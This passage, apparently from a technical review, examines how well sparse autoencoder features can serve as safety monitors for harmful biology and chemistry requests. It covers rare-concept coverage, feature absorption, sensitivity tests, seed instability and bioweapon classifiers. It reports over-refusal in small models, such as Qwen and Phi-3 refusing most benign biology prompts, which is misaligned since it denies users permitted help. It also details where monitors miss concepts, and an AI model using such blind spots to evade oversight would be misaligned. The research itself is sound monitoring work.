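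Converting rank to frequency requires a further assumption. Templeton and colleagues speculate that concepts follow Zipf's law, under which the $n$th most common item in a collection is about $1/n$ times as frequent as the most common one. The rarest concept that still gets a feature would then have a frequency proportional to $1/N$, which is consistent with their counts.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, prove a version of this ordering under weaker assumptions about the dictionary, whose reconstruction error only has to be within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The proof also assumes that the dictionary allows a suitable number of active features and that no two concepts always occur together. A dictionary of width $m$ will then recover every concept whose frequency exceeds a constant times the combined frequency of all concepts ranked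 below the $m$th by frequency. This guarantee is weak. For example, if frequency falls with the square of rank, it covers a number of concepts proportional only to $\sqrt{m}$, although dictionaries recovered far more in simulations.

Rarity causes similar trouble in image models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) describes an attempt to match features to labelled bird attributes. One rare attribute was purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved through its matched feature showed them.

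### A substance named once in ten million tokens

Suppose that ordinary text names a certain toxic substance once in 10 million tokens, and that one mention in 100 is about misusing it. Both figures are invented. The substance would be just common enough to have a better-than-even chance of a feature in the 34-million dictionary. But its misuse would come up once in a billion tokens, so by the frequency rule a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to have one for misuse, 85 times as many as the 34-million dictionary had. If 65% of its features were again dead, its total width would be about 2.9 billion.

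The result depends heavily on the two assumed figures:

| Tokens per mention of the substance | Share of mentions about misuse | Tokens per mention of misuse | Alive features needed, as a multiple of 11.7 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 100 | 10 million | 0.9 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10 | 100 million | 8.5 |
| 10 million | 1 in 100 | 1 billion | 85 |
| 100 million | 1 in 100 | 10 billion | 850 |

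On these figures, a dictionary from 2024 could already have had a feature for the misuse of a widely discussed drug, but it would have been far too small to have one for an obscure precursor chemical.

A sparse autoencoder with a billion features would need about 8.2 trillion encoder and decoder weights for a single layer of Qwen3-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers. That is about a thousand times as many weights as the language model itself has. Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that they had found orders of magnitude fewer features than Claude 3 Sonnet contains. They estimated that finding the rest in every layer would take much more computation than training the model had, and concluded that the field needed far more efficient algorithms.

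The SAE also has to see the concept during training. Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, point out that if tokens were independent, a concept of frequency $p$ would be missing from a sample of $U$ tokens with probability

$$(1-p)^U.$$

If a concept occurs once in a billion tokens, a sample of a billion tokens has a 37% chance of missing it. A sample of three billion has a 95% chance of including it at least once, but one example is hardly enough to learn a feature from. These figures are only a rough guide because related tokens cluster together in real text.

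Koriagin and colleagues' advice on reusing training data could make this worse for rare concepts. They found that SAEs can train on the same stored activations many times with almost no loss of accuracy. For a dictionary of 128,000 features, 160 to 320 million distinct activations were enough. By the formula above, a sample of that size would miss the once-in-a-billion concept 73% to 85% of the time, and training on the same sample again can't add it. The concept is so rare that its absence would barely affect average accuracy.

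### What word counts leave out

The rule comes from things with names, such as zinc and Paris, and it may not carry over to a distinction like misuse, which has no word to search for. A passage about making a nerve agent might run to 200 tokens and involve misuse on all of them. If such a passage came up once in a billion tokens, one token in 5 million would involve misuse, which is above the threshold for the 34-million-feature dictionary. However, the word counts behind the rule also miss relevant tokens, since Templeton and colleagues found that features for countries often fire on descriptions of the country as well as on its name. Counting tokens instead of mentions therefore matters only to the extent that misuse lasts for more tokens per mention than a country or a city does.

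A second problem is that the example treats the misuse of each substance as a separate concept. If the language model uses one direction for misuse in general, the relevant frequency is the total over all substances. With a thousand substances like the one above, misuse would come up once in a million tokens, and even the narrowest of the three dictionaries would have a fair chance of containing a feature for it. This may partly explain why Templeton and colleagues found features for several kinds of dangerous content. The billion-feature estimate applies only to a feature specific to the misuse of one substance.

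A rare concept doesn't always need its own feature, either. Templeton and colleagues note that a feature for large cities that aren't capitals and one for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A feature for the substance and one for misuse might likewise together identify a forbidden request, which would be small-set resolution. But two active features don't show how their concepts are related. A question about how hospitals treat people deliberately poisoned with the substance could activate both, and a policy would normally allow it.

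It is also unclear whether a concept must be common in the SAE's training data or in the model's to get its own feature. Templeton and colleagues couldn't tell, because they trained their SAEs on text that closely resembled the model's training data. If the SAE's data matters, a developer could add more text about the policy's subject, but no choice of SAE data will help with a concept so rare in the model's data that the model never formed a direction for it.

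### New concepts or finer pieces of old ones

How much a wider dictionary helps depends on what the additional features represent. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs of eight widths, from 768 to 98,304 features, on GPT-2 small. They moved features from a wider dictionary into a narrower one, a method they call stitching, and checked whether the reconstruction improved. An improvement means the added features carry information that the narrower dictionary lacked, while a worse reconstruction means they duplicate what it already represented.

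The angle between decoder columns predicts fairly well whether a feature from the wider dictionary will improve the narrower dictionary's reconstruction. Features whose columns had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every column in the narrower dictionary usually improved the reconstruction, and were classed as novel. When the width doubled from 768 to 1,536, 657 of the 1,536 features (43%) were novel. The rest were copies, splits or combinations of existing features. One novel feature fired on the phrase "make sure". On inputs where it was active, the narrower dictionary's error was 0.59 higher than on other inputs, while the wider dictionary's was 0.29 higher.

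The wider dictionary had twice as many features as the narrower one, and 657 of them (43%) were novel. The share would have been 50% if the wider dictionary had kept every old feature and used the rest for new concepts, so most of the added features seem to have represented new concepts. The 43% is probably a little high, because two dictionaries of equal width matched on only 94% of their features. Adding the 657 novel features to the narrower dictionary reduced its error by almost 10%. Doubling the width cut the error by 18% when starting from 768 features, but by only 6% when starting from 49,152.

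Many features in wide dictionaries combine concepts, as a feature for drug recipes would. To study these features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the decoder columns of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each column.

A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. The meta-SAE accounted for 55% of the variance in the decoder columns. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time using only descriptions of the parts; chance is 20%.

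Leask and colleagues consider such combinations undesirable because they make the code sparser without adding information, but the right one could be useful for monitoring. When they tried to predict known properties of text, such as the sentiment of a review, from single features, accuracy did not rise steadily with width, and the pattern differed across their eight datasets. They studied only two small language models and no dictionary nearly as wide as those for Claude 3 Sonnet.

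Peng and colleagues found that features were more stable across dictionary sizes. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector. About 70% of the features in a 4,096-feature dictionary had a close match in all five wider dictionaries. General features could also reappear in wider dictionaries after splitting into more specific ones. As the dictionaries grew, the best feature for detecting words that begin with "a" became less accurate and then improved again.

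This dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the narrower dictionaries use as many active features as the widest, which suggests that too tight a limit on active features caused the splitting. That explanation is compatible with Dorrell's proof that an optimal dictionary can't contain both a general feature and a specific one nested inside it, because the proof assumes a penalty on the strength of every active feature. Peng and colleagues only cap the number of active features, so the general feature can stay active without penalty until the cap is reached. But their results are for embeddings of whole texts and may not hold for the token-by-token activations that a monitor would read.

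A sparsity penalty that is too weak can also cause features to split. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), small networks learned logic tasks with a limited number of meaningful features. As the dictionary grew, the number of features an SAE found levelled off under a moderate penalty but kept growing under a very weak one, even though there were no more meaningful features to find. A feature count therefore means little unless the sparsity penalty suits the model and the dictionary width.

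### Capacity lost to curved features

The frequency rule assumes that each concept takes one feature, but some concepts have more structure than a single direction can represent. The days of the week, for instance, form a cycle in GPT-2's activations. Michaud and colleagues call such a structure a feature manifold. When they trained SAEs on points from a circle, adding features kept lowering the loss, with each feature active on a shorter arc, and the gains stopped only after dozens of features. A large dictionary might similarly use many features for a common concept and leave too few for rare ones.

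To estimate the damage, they assume that the frequency of the $i$th most common concept is proportional to $i^{-(1+\alpha)}$, and that the loss on each concept falls as $n^{-\beta}$ when it gets $n$ features. A small $\beta$ means that each concept goes on rewarding additional features for a long time. If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, the number of distinct concepts covered by a dictionary of width $N$ grows only as

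$$D(N) \propto N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$, a dictionary ten times as wide covers only about 6.3 times as many concepts. In a simulation where only the most common concept was a manifold, a dictionary of 100 million features covered 3 million concepts, and the other 97 million features would all count as alive.

We can't tell from the Claude 3 Sonnet counts whether this happens in practice. In the scaling model, the frequency a concept needs to get a feature falls as $N^{-(1+\beta)}$ when manifolds take up most of the capacity and as $N^{-(1+\alpha)}$ when they don't. The observed threshold fell roughly as $N^{-1}$, which is consistent with either case if its exponent, $\beta$ or $\alpha$, is small. Michaud and colleagues also leave the question open. They found that SAEs stopped adding features early on toy manifolds whose points varied in their distance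 from the centre. If real manifolds are like that, the problem may not arise.

### Error that width does not remove

An SAE's reconstruction may preserve a distinction that has no feature of its own, but it also leaves out part of every activation. In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied this missing part in published SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They fitted a linear map to predict an SAE's error from the original activation, then split the error into the part the map predicts and the remainder, which they call nonlinear error.

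In the middle layers of the Gemma models, across several orders of magnitude of width, wider dictionaries had less linear error, but nonlinear error stayed about the same when the number of active features per token was similar. In other layers, nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though there were too few SAEs to be sure. The wider dictionaries did badly on mostly the same tokens as the narrower ones.

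The nonlinear error doesn't seem to consist mainly of concepts that a wider dictionary would capture. Engels and colleagues trained new SAEs on each part of the error from one dictionary. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences are modest, but they support this conclusion. A slower search for the best combination of existing features reduced the total error by 3 to 5% and left the nonlinear part almost unchanged. Allowing more active features did reduce the nonlinear part, but made the code less sparse.

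The dictionaries that Koriagin and colleagues trained on Llama 3.1 8B also approached a limit. With 32 active features per token, the share of variance explained rose from 65.3% to 68.1%, 70.3% and 72.0% as the width doubled from 16,000 to 128,000. Their fitted curve levels off at 76.0% for any width and any amount of data. A different type of SAE with about 100 active features per token explained 76.3% at a width of 32,000, so the limit applies to a particular level of sparsity.

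This doesn't establish that policy distinctions lie in the unexplained part. But if one does, a linear probe on the raw activations could still detect it, even though a wider dictionary of the same sparsity might miss it.

### The largest dictionaries in 2026

The widest dictionaries in this literature still come from the first large experiments. Shi and colleagues describe one with 16 million features that OpenAI researchers trained on GPT-4. Up to 90% of features can die at such widths, but changes to the training kept the share to 7%. That leaves about 15 million live features, more than the 34-million-feature dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has. If the rule holds for GPT-4, the frequency threshold would be about one mention in 15 million tokens. Shi and colleagues stress that a low share of dead features doesn't show that the rest match concepts in the model.

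Recent public releases cover more models and layers, but their dictionaries are much narrower. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides SAEs for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, up to 27 billion parameters. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) covers seven Alibaba models, the largest with 35 billion parameters, and its dictionaries have 32,000 to 128,000 features.

*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates dictionaries of only 16,000 and 65,000 features. The millions in the title are presumably a total over many dictionaries, since separate dictionaries for three sites in each of 28 layers come to about 5.5 million features for the smallest model alone. The same concept can have a feature in every layer, so this total is a poor measure of how many rare concepts the dictionaries cover. In the attention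 layers, the wider dictionaries also preserved the model's performance less reliably than the narrower ones.

If the frequency rule carries over to these models, a dictionary of 128,000 features will usually lack a dedicated feature for anything that appears less than once in about 128,000 tokens. The substance in the example is mentioned once in 10 million tokens, which is nearly 80 times rarer, so even its name would probably lack a feature.

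## Do features fire wherever their concept appears?

A dictionary can contain a feature for a concept and still miss many of the concept's occurrences. To measure how many, researchers need text in which they already know where the concept occurs. Spelling concepts such as "begins with S" meet this need because they can be checked from the word itself.

### The first-letter test

Chanin and colleagues tested letter features in the paper that introduced absorption. They showed Gemma-2-2b a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and recorded the activation on that word. Every word was a single token of English letters, so its spelling settled the label without the disagreement that might arise over whether a chemistry question is harmful. The model also names first letters accurately when prompted, so an inability to identify the letter can't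 explain why a feature fails to fire.

For each letter, the researchers trained a linear probe on 80% of the words and kept 20% for testing. They then took SAEs with about 16,000 or 65,000 features from Gemma Scope, Google's published collection for its Gemma 2 models. In each one, they picked the feature whose encoder vector was closest in direction to the probe. Most letters had one or two obvious candidates, and choosing the feature with a k-sparse probe ($k = 1$) gave nearly the same results. They measured each feature's precision $P$ and its recall $R$, which here is the same thing as sensitivity, and combined them in the F1 score, which is high only if both are high:

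$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

No dictionary matched the probes, and the kind of error depended on L0, the number of features active per token. At a low L0, the letter features rarely fired on the wrong words but missed many of the right ones, and at a high L0 the reverse was true. On average, F1 was highest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. But the best setting differed between letters, and rare letters such as Z did best in the sparsest dictionaries. If policy categories behave like letters, a company that monitors several of them with one dictionary will probably get low recall on some and low precision on others.

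In one layer 3 dictionary with 16,000 features and an L0 of 59, feature 6510 looks like a detector for words that begin with S. Its F1 score is 0.81, which is consistent with, for example, 90% precision and 74% recall. It fires on most of these words but not on "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of that word, fires instead. Feature 1085 is only about a fifth as aligned with the probe for S as feature 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of the S direction to the reconstruction.

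To check that the language model uses this signal, Chanin and colleagues ablated features one at a time, setting each to zero, and measured how far the model's score for the correct letter fell relative to its average score for the other letters. On "short", ablating feature 1085 had an effect of more than 6, while no other feature's effect reached 0.5. After they removed the S direction from feature 1085, ablating the feature no longer had a significant effect.

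A monitor that relied on feature 6510 would miss "short" every time, which is worse than missing words at random. Suppose a feature has a sensitivity of 80% and a request contains five relevant tokens. If the misses were random, the feature would miss all five in only about 0.03% of such requests. But absorption affects the same tokens every time, so in the earlier example, the "dangerous substance" feature could miss all five mentions of sarin in a request.

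The same gaps affect attempts to control a model through a feature. Chanin and colleagues turned off the feature for a word's true first letter and turned on the feature for a different letter, to see whether the model would name that letter instead. The average effect was substantial in the best dictionaries, but the edit worked completely on some words and had no effect on others.

### Measuring absorption across dictionaries

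A letter feature can miss a word for reasons other than absorption. To count only absorption, Chanin and colleagues looked at words that the probe classified correctly but on which every main feature for the letter was silent. If a letter's feature had split, as L had into uppercase and lowercase, all the parts had to be silent. They then ablated the features that did fire. A word counted as absorbed if the feature with the largest effect led the next one by at least 1.0 and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction (a cosine similarity above 0.025). The absorption rate is

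$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{number of absorbed words}}{\text{number of words the probe correctly assigns to the letter}}.$$

The absorption rate rose with SAE width and sparsity, and it varied greatly between letters. Absorption occurred in every SAE the researchers tested, including ones they trained on small models from Alibaba and Meta. The measure probably understates the problem, because it excludes cases where the main feature fires weakly or where several features share the absorbed signal. It also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2b. By then, the model has copied the letter from the word to the position where it will answer, so ablating features on the word has little effect.

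Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, turned the test into a standard benchmark measure that works at every layer. Their version also detects partial absorption and cases where several features absorb the signal together. Chanin and colleagues had outlined one way to do this without ablation, which is to calculate how much of the probe's direction $\mathbf{d}$ each feature supplies:

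$$\text{share of feature } i = \frac{f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{W}^{\text{dec}}_{\cdot,i}\cdot\mathbf{d}}{\mathbf{x}\cdot\mathbf{d}}$$

A word then counts as absorbed if the main features supply little of the direction and a few other features supply much of it.

*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) illustrates the benchmark's score with ten words that begin with S. If the main feature fires on seven and other features cover the remaining three, absorption is 30%. If no other feature covered those three, the main feature would still miss them, but the misses wouldn't count as absorption, so a low score doesn't guarantee high sensitivity. A monitor that uses only the main feature would miss the same three words in both cases. Adding features to the monitor could fix this only in the first case, where other features in the dictionary carry the missing signal.

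Karvonen and colleagues applied their benchmark to more than 200 SAEs of seven types, each with roughly 4,000 to 65,000 features. Matryoshka SAEs had the best absorption scores, even though they were slightly worse on the usual measures of reconstruction and sparsity. A developer who chose an SAE for monitoring by those measures could therefore pick one whose features more often fail to fire where their concept appears.

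First-letter features may be unusually prone to absorption. Every word has a first letter, so any feature for a common word could absorb part of a letter's direction. A concept like "harmful chemistry" has fewer common special cases, so it might lose less to absorption.

Letter features may also do badly because the model doesn't represent letters as simple directions. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, avoid that uncertainty by generating artificial activations from 16,384 known concepts, each with its own direction. About two-thirds of the concepts belong to hierarchies, and some are correlated. The researchers trained five types of SAE with 4,096 features each and compared every feature with the concept it matched best. The same trade-off between precision and recall appeared as L0 changed, and no type of SAE was perfect. They argue that a design that fails under such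 favourable conditions is unlikely to work on a real model. Part of the failure may come from the narrow dictionaries, since hedging is likely when there are four times as many concepts as features. But the researchers chose this ratio because they expect real models to contain more concepts than any dictionary has features.

### Testing features on new texts

For most concepts, labels can't be read off a word's spelling. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, avoid needing labels by starting from texts that activate a feature. For each feature, they gave GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model, 15 short examples, each an activating token with ten tokens on either side, and asked it to write new texts with the same shared traits. They then ran ten new texts through the language model. The feature's sensitivity score is the share of those texts that activated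 it.

The researchers gave GPT-4.1-mini no description of the feature. When they included automatically generated descriptions in early trials, the new texts activated the features less often, apparently because some descriptions were too general. Leaving descriptions out also means that a bad description can't be the cause of a low score.

Their most detailed results come from a Gemma Scope dictionary with about a million features. Most of the features they tested scored well on sensitivity. They also gave each feature an interpretability score, which measures how accurately a language model can use a description of the feature to predict which texts activate it. Of the 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (about one in 16) had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, meaning they missed at least half of the new texts. Of those 82, 23 (about one in 59 of the 1,347) had a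 sensitivity of 0.2 or less, meaning they missed at least four-fifths.

The correlation between the two scores was only 0.24, so someone who chose a feature for a monitor by reading its examples would have little indication that it was one of the 82.

A low score could also mean that GPT-4.1-mini had misunderstood the examples. To check this, Tian and colleagues showed human annotators 102 texts, each alongside real examples for a feature with high interpretability. Sixty-two were new texts that had failed to activate the feature, 24 were more real examples, and 16 were written for a different feature. The annotators, who included at least one of the researchers, didn't know which were which. They rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable" from the examples, compared with 83% of the real ones. They rated only one of the 62 failed texts "unrelated".

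This is good evidence that the misses are mostly real, though the sample is small. A few sensitivity scores may still be too low. Eight highly interpretable features scored zero, and three of them may have done so because the new texts opened with the words that should have activated the feature, with no context before them.

Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew wider, from between 0.92 and 0.94 with about 65,000 features to between 0.85 and 0.87 with a million, so the share of misses roughly doubled. At a given width, sensitivity was somewhat higher when more features were active per token. The decline with width remained after Tian and colleagues adjusted for how often features fire, and it also appeared in smaller dictionaries of seven types, including Matryoshka SAEs. Wider dictionaries are more likely to contain a feature for a rare concept, but this result suggests their features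 are less reliable on average.

These averages cover only the features that still fired on at least 90% of their examples after the researchers cut those examples down to 21 tokens. This filter removed 51% of the features in the dictionaries with 65,000 and 79% in those with a million. The trend with dictionary width was the same at other cutoffs, so the filter doesn't seem to have created it. But a policy monitor may need features that depend on more than 21 tokens of context. For instance, a feature that tracked the would-be burglar's purpose up to his final question might stop firing without his earlier sentences, and the study would then exclude it.

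The study also required each feature to have 15 activating examples in two million tokens, or about one every 133,000 tokens. The toxic substance in the earlier example appears once in 10 million tokens, so a feature for it would almost certainly not qualify. The remaining features are relatively common and need little context, while policy distinctions are often rare and need more context.

Even a perfect sensitivity score would leave two gaps. One arises because the new texts resemble examples on which the feature already fires. If a "dangerous substance" feature never fires on sarin, sarin probably won't be among its activating examples, and it may not appear in the new texts either. The feature could score 1.0 while missing every request about sarin. The first-letter test would catch an equivalent failure, because its word list doesn't depend on the feature.

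The test also contains no near misses, so a feature that fires on both overviews of methamphetamine and recipes for it can still score 1.0. The letter test does include negative examples, but they are words that begin with other letters, which are much easier to distinguish than curious and dangerous questions. Good results on either test would therefore show that a feature detects its topic well, but not that it resolves a policy distinction. Poor results are more informative, since a feature that misses half the texts about its topic will probably miss many of the forbidden ones too.

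Rewording can also switch features off, as *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) finds for inputs with consistent meanings.

### Training the same dictionary twice

SAE training starts from random weights set by a number called the seed. If a dictionary lists the concepts that a language model uses, two dictionaries trained on the same data with different seeds should contain mostly the same features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) found that they often don't.

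"Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features" paired each feature in one dictionary with a feature in another to maximize total similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder columns. It counted a feature as shared only if both pairings agreed and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of 131,000 features trained on Meta's Llama 3 8B shared 30% of their features. Two dictionaries of 32,000 features trained on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model, shared 42%. Among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight.

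Overlap fell as dictionaries became wider and rose with longer training. ReLU dictionaries with a penalty on activation strength overlapped more than the TopK dictionaries in this test, which keep a fixed number of features active on each token. These differences help explain why Leask and colleagues found a 94% match between two dictionaries for GPT-2 small, which were narrower and used ReLU.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 dictionaries on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, and calculated how often each feature in one dictionary had a close match in the others. The average was about 75%, well above the figures for Llama and Pythia, probably in part because the dictionaries were narrower and a match depended only on the decoder columns.

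The average hides two groups. Many features reappeared in almost every dictionary, while a smaller number reappeared in almost none. The shares varied with the type of SAE, as these results for GPT-2 show. (JumpReLU, the type used in Gemma Scope, gives each feature its own learned threshold.)

| Type of SAE | L0 | Variance explained | Features found in at most 5% of other dictionaries | Features found in at least 95% |
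|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83.3% | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 9.8% | 52.2% |

The ReLU dictionaries were the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. In the TopK dictionaries, about 8% of the features were still unstable after 10 billion training tokens. On Gemma-2-2b, few features were unstable at any width, but in the middle layer the share of features that almost always reappeared fell from 56% to 48% as the width rose from 16,384 to 65,536.

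Unstable features mostly concern details of spelling. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of their automatic descriptions, but in only 11% of those for stable features, which more often concerned phrases and broader groups of meanings. Removing unstable features did little harm to the reconstruction. A common topic such as chemistry is therefore likely to get a stable feature. Rare policy concepts are less certain to get one, because unstable features fired less often than stable ones. But unstable features still fired on about one token in 550 on average, far more often than nerve agents come up in ordinary text, so the experiment gives little direct evidence about features for concepts that rare.

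Because a dictionary's features depend on its seed, a failed search for a policy feature is hard to interpret. If a dictionary has no feature for drug recipes, another seed might have produced one. Paulo and Belrose compared two dictionaries and found features with clear descriptions in one that had no counterpart in the other, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Searching several dictionaries would help, but those in a public collection may share a seed. According to Paulo and Belrose, Google used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so agreement between those dictionaries may partly reflect their common starting point.

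When a feature doesn't reappear in a dictionary trained from another seed, that dictionary may still capture the same information. Gerasimov and colleagues found that unstable features from different seeds lie in much the same region of activation space but divide it differently. They reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 concepts had their own directions and 20 shared a single plane. Features for the 80 reappeared in nearly every dictionary, while features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. If the variants of a forbidden request are similarly crowded together, a classifier that uses many features could work with any seed, while a monitor that relies on one named feature might work with only some.

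A company that retrains its dictionary, or trains one for a new model, therefore has to find the feature again and test it on labelled requests, even if the feature's description is convincing. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Few of the features reappeared across seeds, but automatic descriptions of them could still receive high interpretability scores.

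## Harmful and legitimate biology and chemistry: classifier experiments

Most tests of SAE features on requests forbidden by safety policies involve biology, particularly biological weapons, and hardly any involve chemistry. In the biology experiments, some researchers train classifiers on features to separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Others suppress features that seem to represent hazardous knowledge and measure how much harmless knowledge the language model also loses.

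### Anthropic's bioweapons classifiers

*Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* (Bricken, Marcus and colleagues, 2024), from Anthropic's interpretability team, compares features with raw activations as inputs to a bioweapons classifier. The team trained linear classifiers on synthetic prompts labelled harmful or harmless, then tested them on several more synthetic sets and one set written by people. They ask readers to treat the results like preliminary experiments that a colleague describes at a lab meeting.

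The team used a small 18-layer model and Claude 3 Sonnet, whose SAE had a million features. They trained both models' SAEs on extra biology text to improve the biology features. One version of the classifier used only the activations on a prompt's last token. The other used max-pooling, which takes the highest value each feature (or each number in the raw activation) reaches anywhere in the prompt.

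With max-pooling, features matched or slightly outperformed raw activations on the synthetic sets. On the human-written set, the last token worked better than max-pooling, and for Claude 3 Sonnet, raw activations slightly outperformed features. The extra biology text improved results on every set except the human-written one. Bricken and colleagues suspect that max-pooling led the classifier to overfit the synthetic data, because it supplies about 100 times as many active features per prompt. Features had no advantage on the human-written set, which is probably the better guide to performance in use because real requests come from people.

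Features had a clearer advantage on disguised prompts. The researchers translated one synthetic set into languages such as Korean and Hebrew, and encoded prompts in base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols. On this set, the feature classifier had an AUROC of 0.96, against 0.90 for raw activations, so it ranked a harmless prompt above a harmful one in about 4% of pairs instead of 10%. This comparison used a dictionary trained on data that was 90% biology.

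In one example, a student asked about the long-term complications of pneumonia. The raw-activation classifier changed its classification when the question was written in text-message shorthand, while the feature classifier rated it harmless in both forms. This stability matters for policies like Anthropic's. But the question is far from the boundary between harmful and legitimate requests, and a high AUROC on such prompts doesn't establish how the classifier would treat a vaccine researcher's questions.

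Bricken and colleagues also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to reconstruct. It performed about as well as the classifiers on features and on raw activations, so the features had not captured all the information that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. One possible reason is that the sparsity penalty makes features fire too weakly, which leaves a little of each one in the residual. Adding the residual classifier's output to the features closed the gap in the cases where features had done worse than raw activations.

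### Topics in a decision tree

A linear classifier may give weight to hundreds of features, which makes it hard for a person to check. Bricken and colleagues therefore also trained decision trees, which classify a prompt by a short series of yes-or-no tests. In a simplified tree with two levels, every test came down to whether a particular feature had fired. The tree used three features, which fired on:

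- mentions of contagious or dangerous pathogens
- how to turn something into an aerosol
- how to keep a pathogen viable

A request that combines these features is more worrying than one involving a single feature, even though none of them is a bioweapons feature. Small-set resolution relies on such combinations.

However, all three features represent topics rather than the user's intent. A hospital hygienist who asks how long a virus survives in the air of a ward might activate all three. The tree therefore narrows a broad subject to a sensitive part of it, where legitimate specialists also work.

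The trees were also less accurate than the linear classifiers, even with the five levels the researchers chose for their comparison. Trees built on features did beat trees built on raw activations, as one would expect if single features correspond to meaningful concepts more often than single numbers in an activation do.

### A feature for academic formatting

Because people can read the features behind a classification, Bricken and colleagues could see what their classifier had learned from the synthetic data. One feature that counted strongly towards "harmless" fired on instructions about academic formatting, such as word counts and italics. It was active in 10% to 15% of the prompts in three of the synthetic sets, mostly harmless ones.

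Academic formatting did correlate with harmless requests in the classifier's training data, but it has no bearing on whether an answer would help someone build a weapon. When the researchers removed the feature and retrained the classifier, performance fell on most of the synthetic sets and stayed about the same on the human-written one. So part of the classifier's success on synthetic prompts came from recognising a style of writing.

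Further tests showed that the raw-activation classifier relied on the same cue. The fault was in the data, and the dictionary made it visible. Bricken and colleagues consider features particularly well suited to finding such accidental correlations in labelled text. Features can help in this way even if they don't resolve the policy distinction.

Bricken and colleagues conclude that raw activations are a strong baseline and may be preferable when performance matters more than the specific benefits of features.

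### Refusals and graded biology prompts

If a dictionary has features for hazardous biology, they should become more active as prompts move from harmless to hazardous biology. *BioRefusalAudit* (DeLeeuw, 2026) tested this during a weekend hackathon, using 75 prompts in three grades: 23 benign, 30 dual-use (useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes) and 22 "hazard-adjacent". Some prompts were direct, while others used an educational, role-play or deliberately obscure framing.

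None of the five small models that DeLeeuw tested separated the grades cleanly. Qwen 2.5 1.5B refused 83% of the benign prompts, and Phi-3-mini refused 87%. Llama 3.2 1B did best, refusing 30% of the benign prompts and 91% of the hazard-adjacent ones.

For Gemma 2 2B, DeLeeuw also compared the model's answers with features from a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 16,000 features. The comparison used a divergence score:

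$$D = 1 - \cos\left(\mathbf{f},\ \mathbf{T}^{\top}\mathbf{s}\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{f}$ holds the average activity of five groups of features (biology, hazard vocabulary, refusal, hedging and deception). The vector $\mathbf{s}$ describes the answer, for instance as a refusal or as compliance, and the matrix $\mathbf{T}$ maps it to the feature activity that normally accompanies such an answer. A high $D$ means the features don't match the answer, as when a model refuses while its hazard features stay active.

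The average score was 0.467 for benign prompts and 0.669 for hazard-adjacent ones. But the 95% confidence intervals for dual-use prompts (0.612 to 0.697) and hazard-adjacent prompts (0.619 to 0.715) almost coincide, so the score didn't separate the two grades nearest to the line. The score also depends on the model's answers, not just its features. Gemma hedged on every hazard-adjacent prompt and answered most of the others, which could account for some of the differences in score.

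A follow-up with 100 more explicit prompts per grade tested the features more directly. The model complied with 84 of the benign prompts, 76 of the dual-use ones and 33 of the hazard-adjacent ones, and the refusal features were active in 82, 76 and 33 of those cases. The number of active cases fell because the model complied less often, but the features were active almost every time it did comply, whatever the grade. DeLeeuw suggests that they may detect biology instead of hazard.

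The hazard features were not much better. If this count also covers only refusals, they were active in 5 of the 16 refusals of benign prompts (31%), 19 of the 24 refusals of dual-use prompts (79%) and 39 of the 67 refusals of hazard-adjacent prompts (58%). They were therefore active more often for dual-use prompts than for hazard-adjacent ones, the most hazardous grade.

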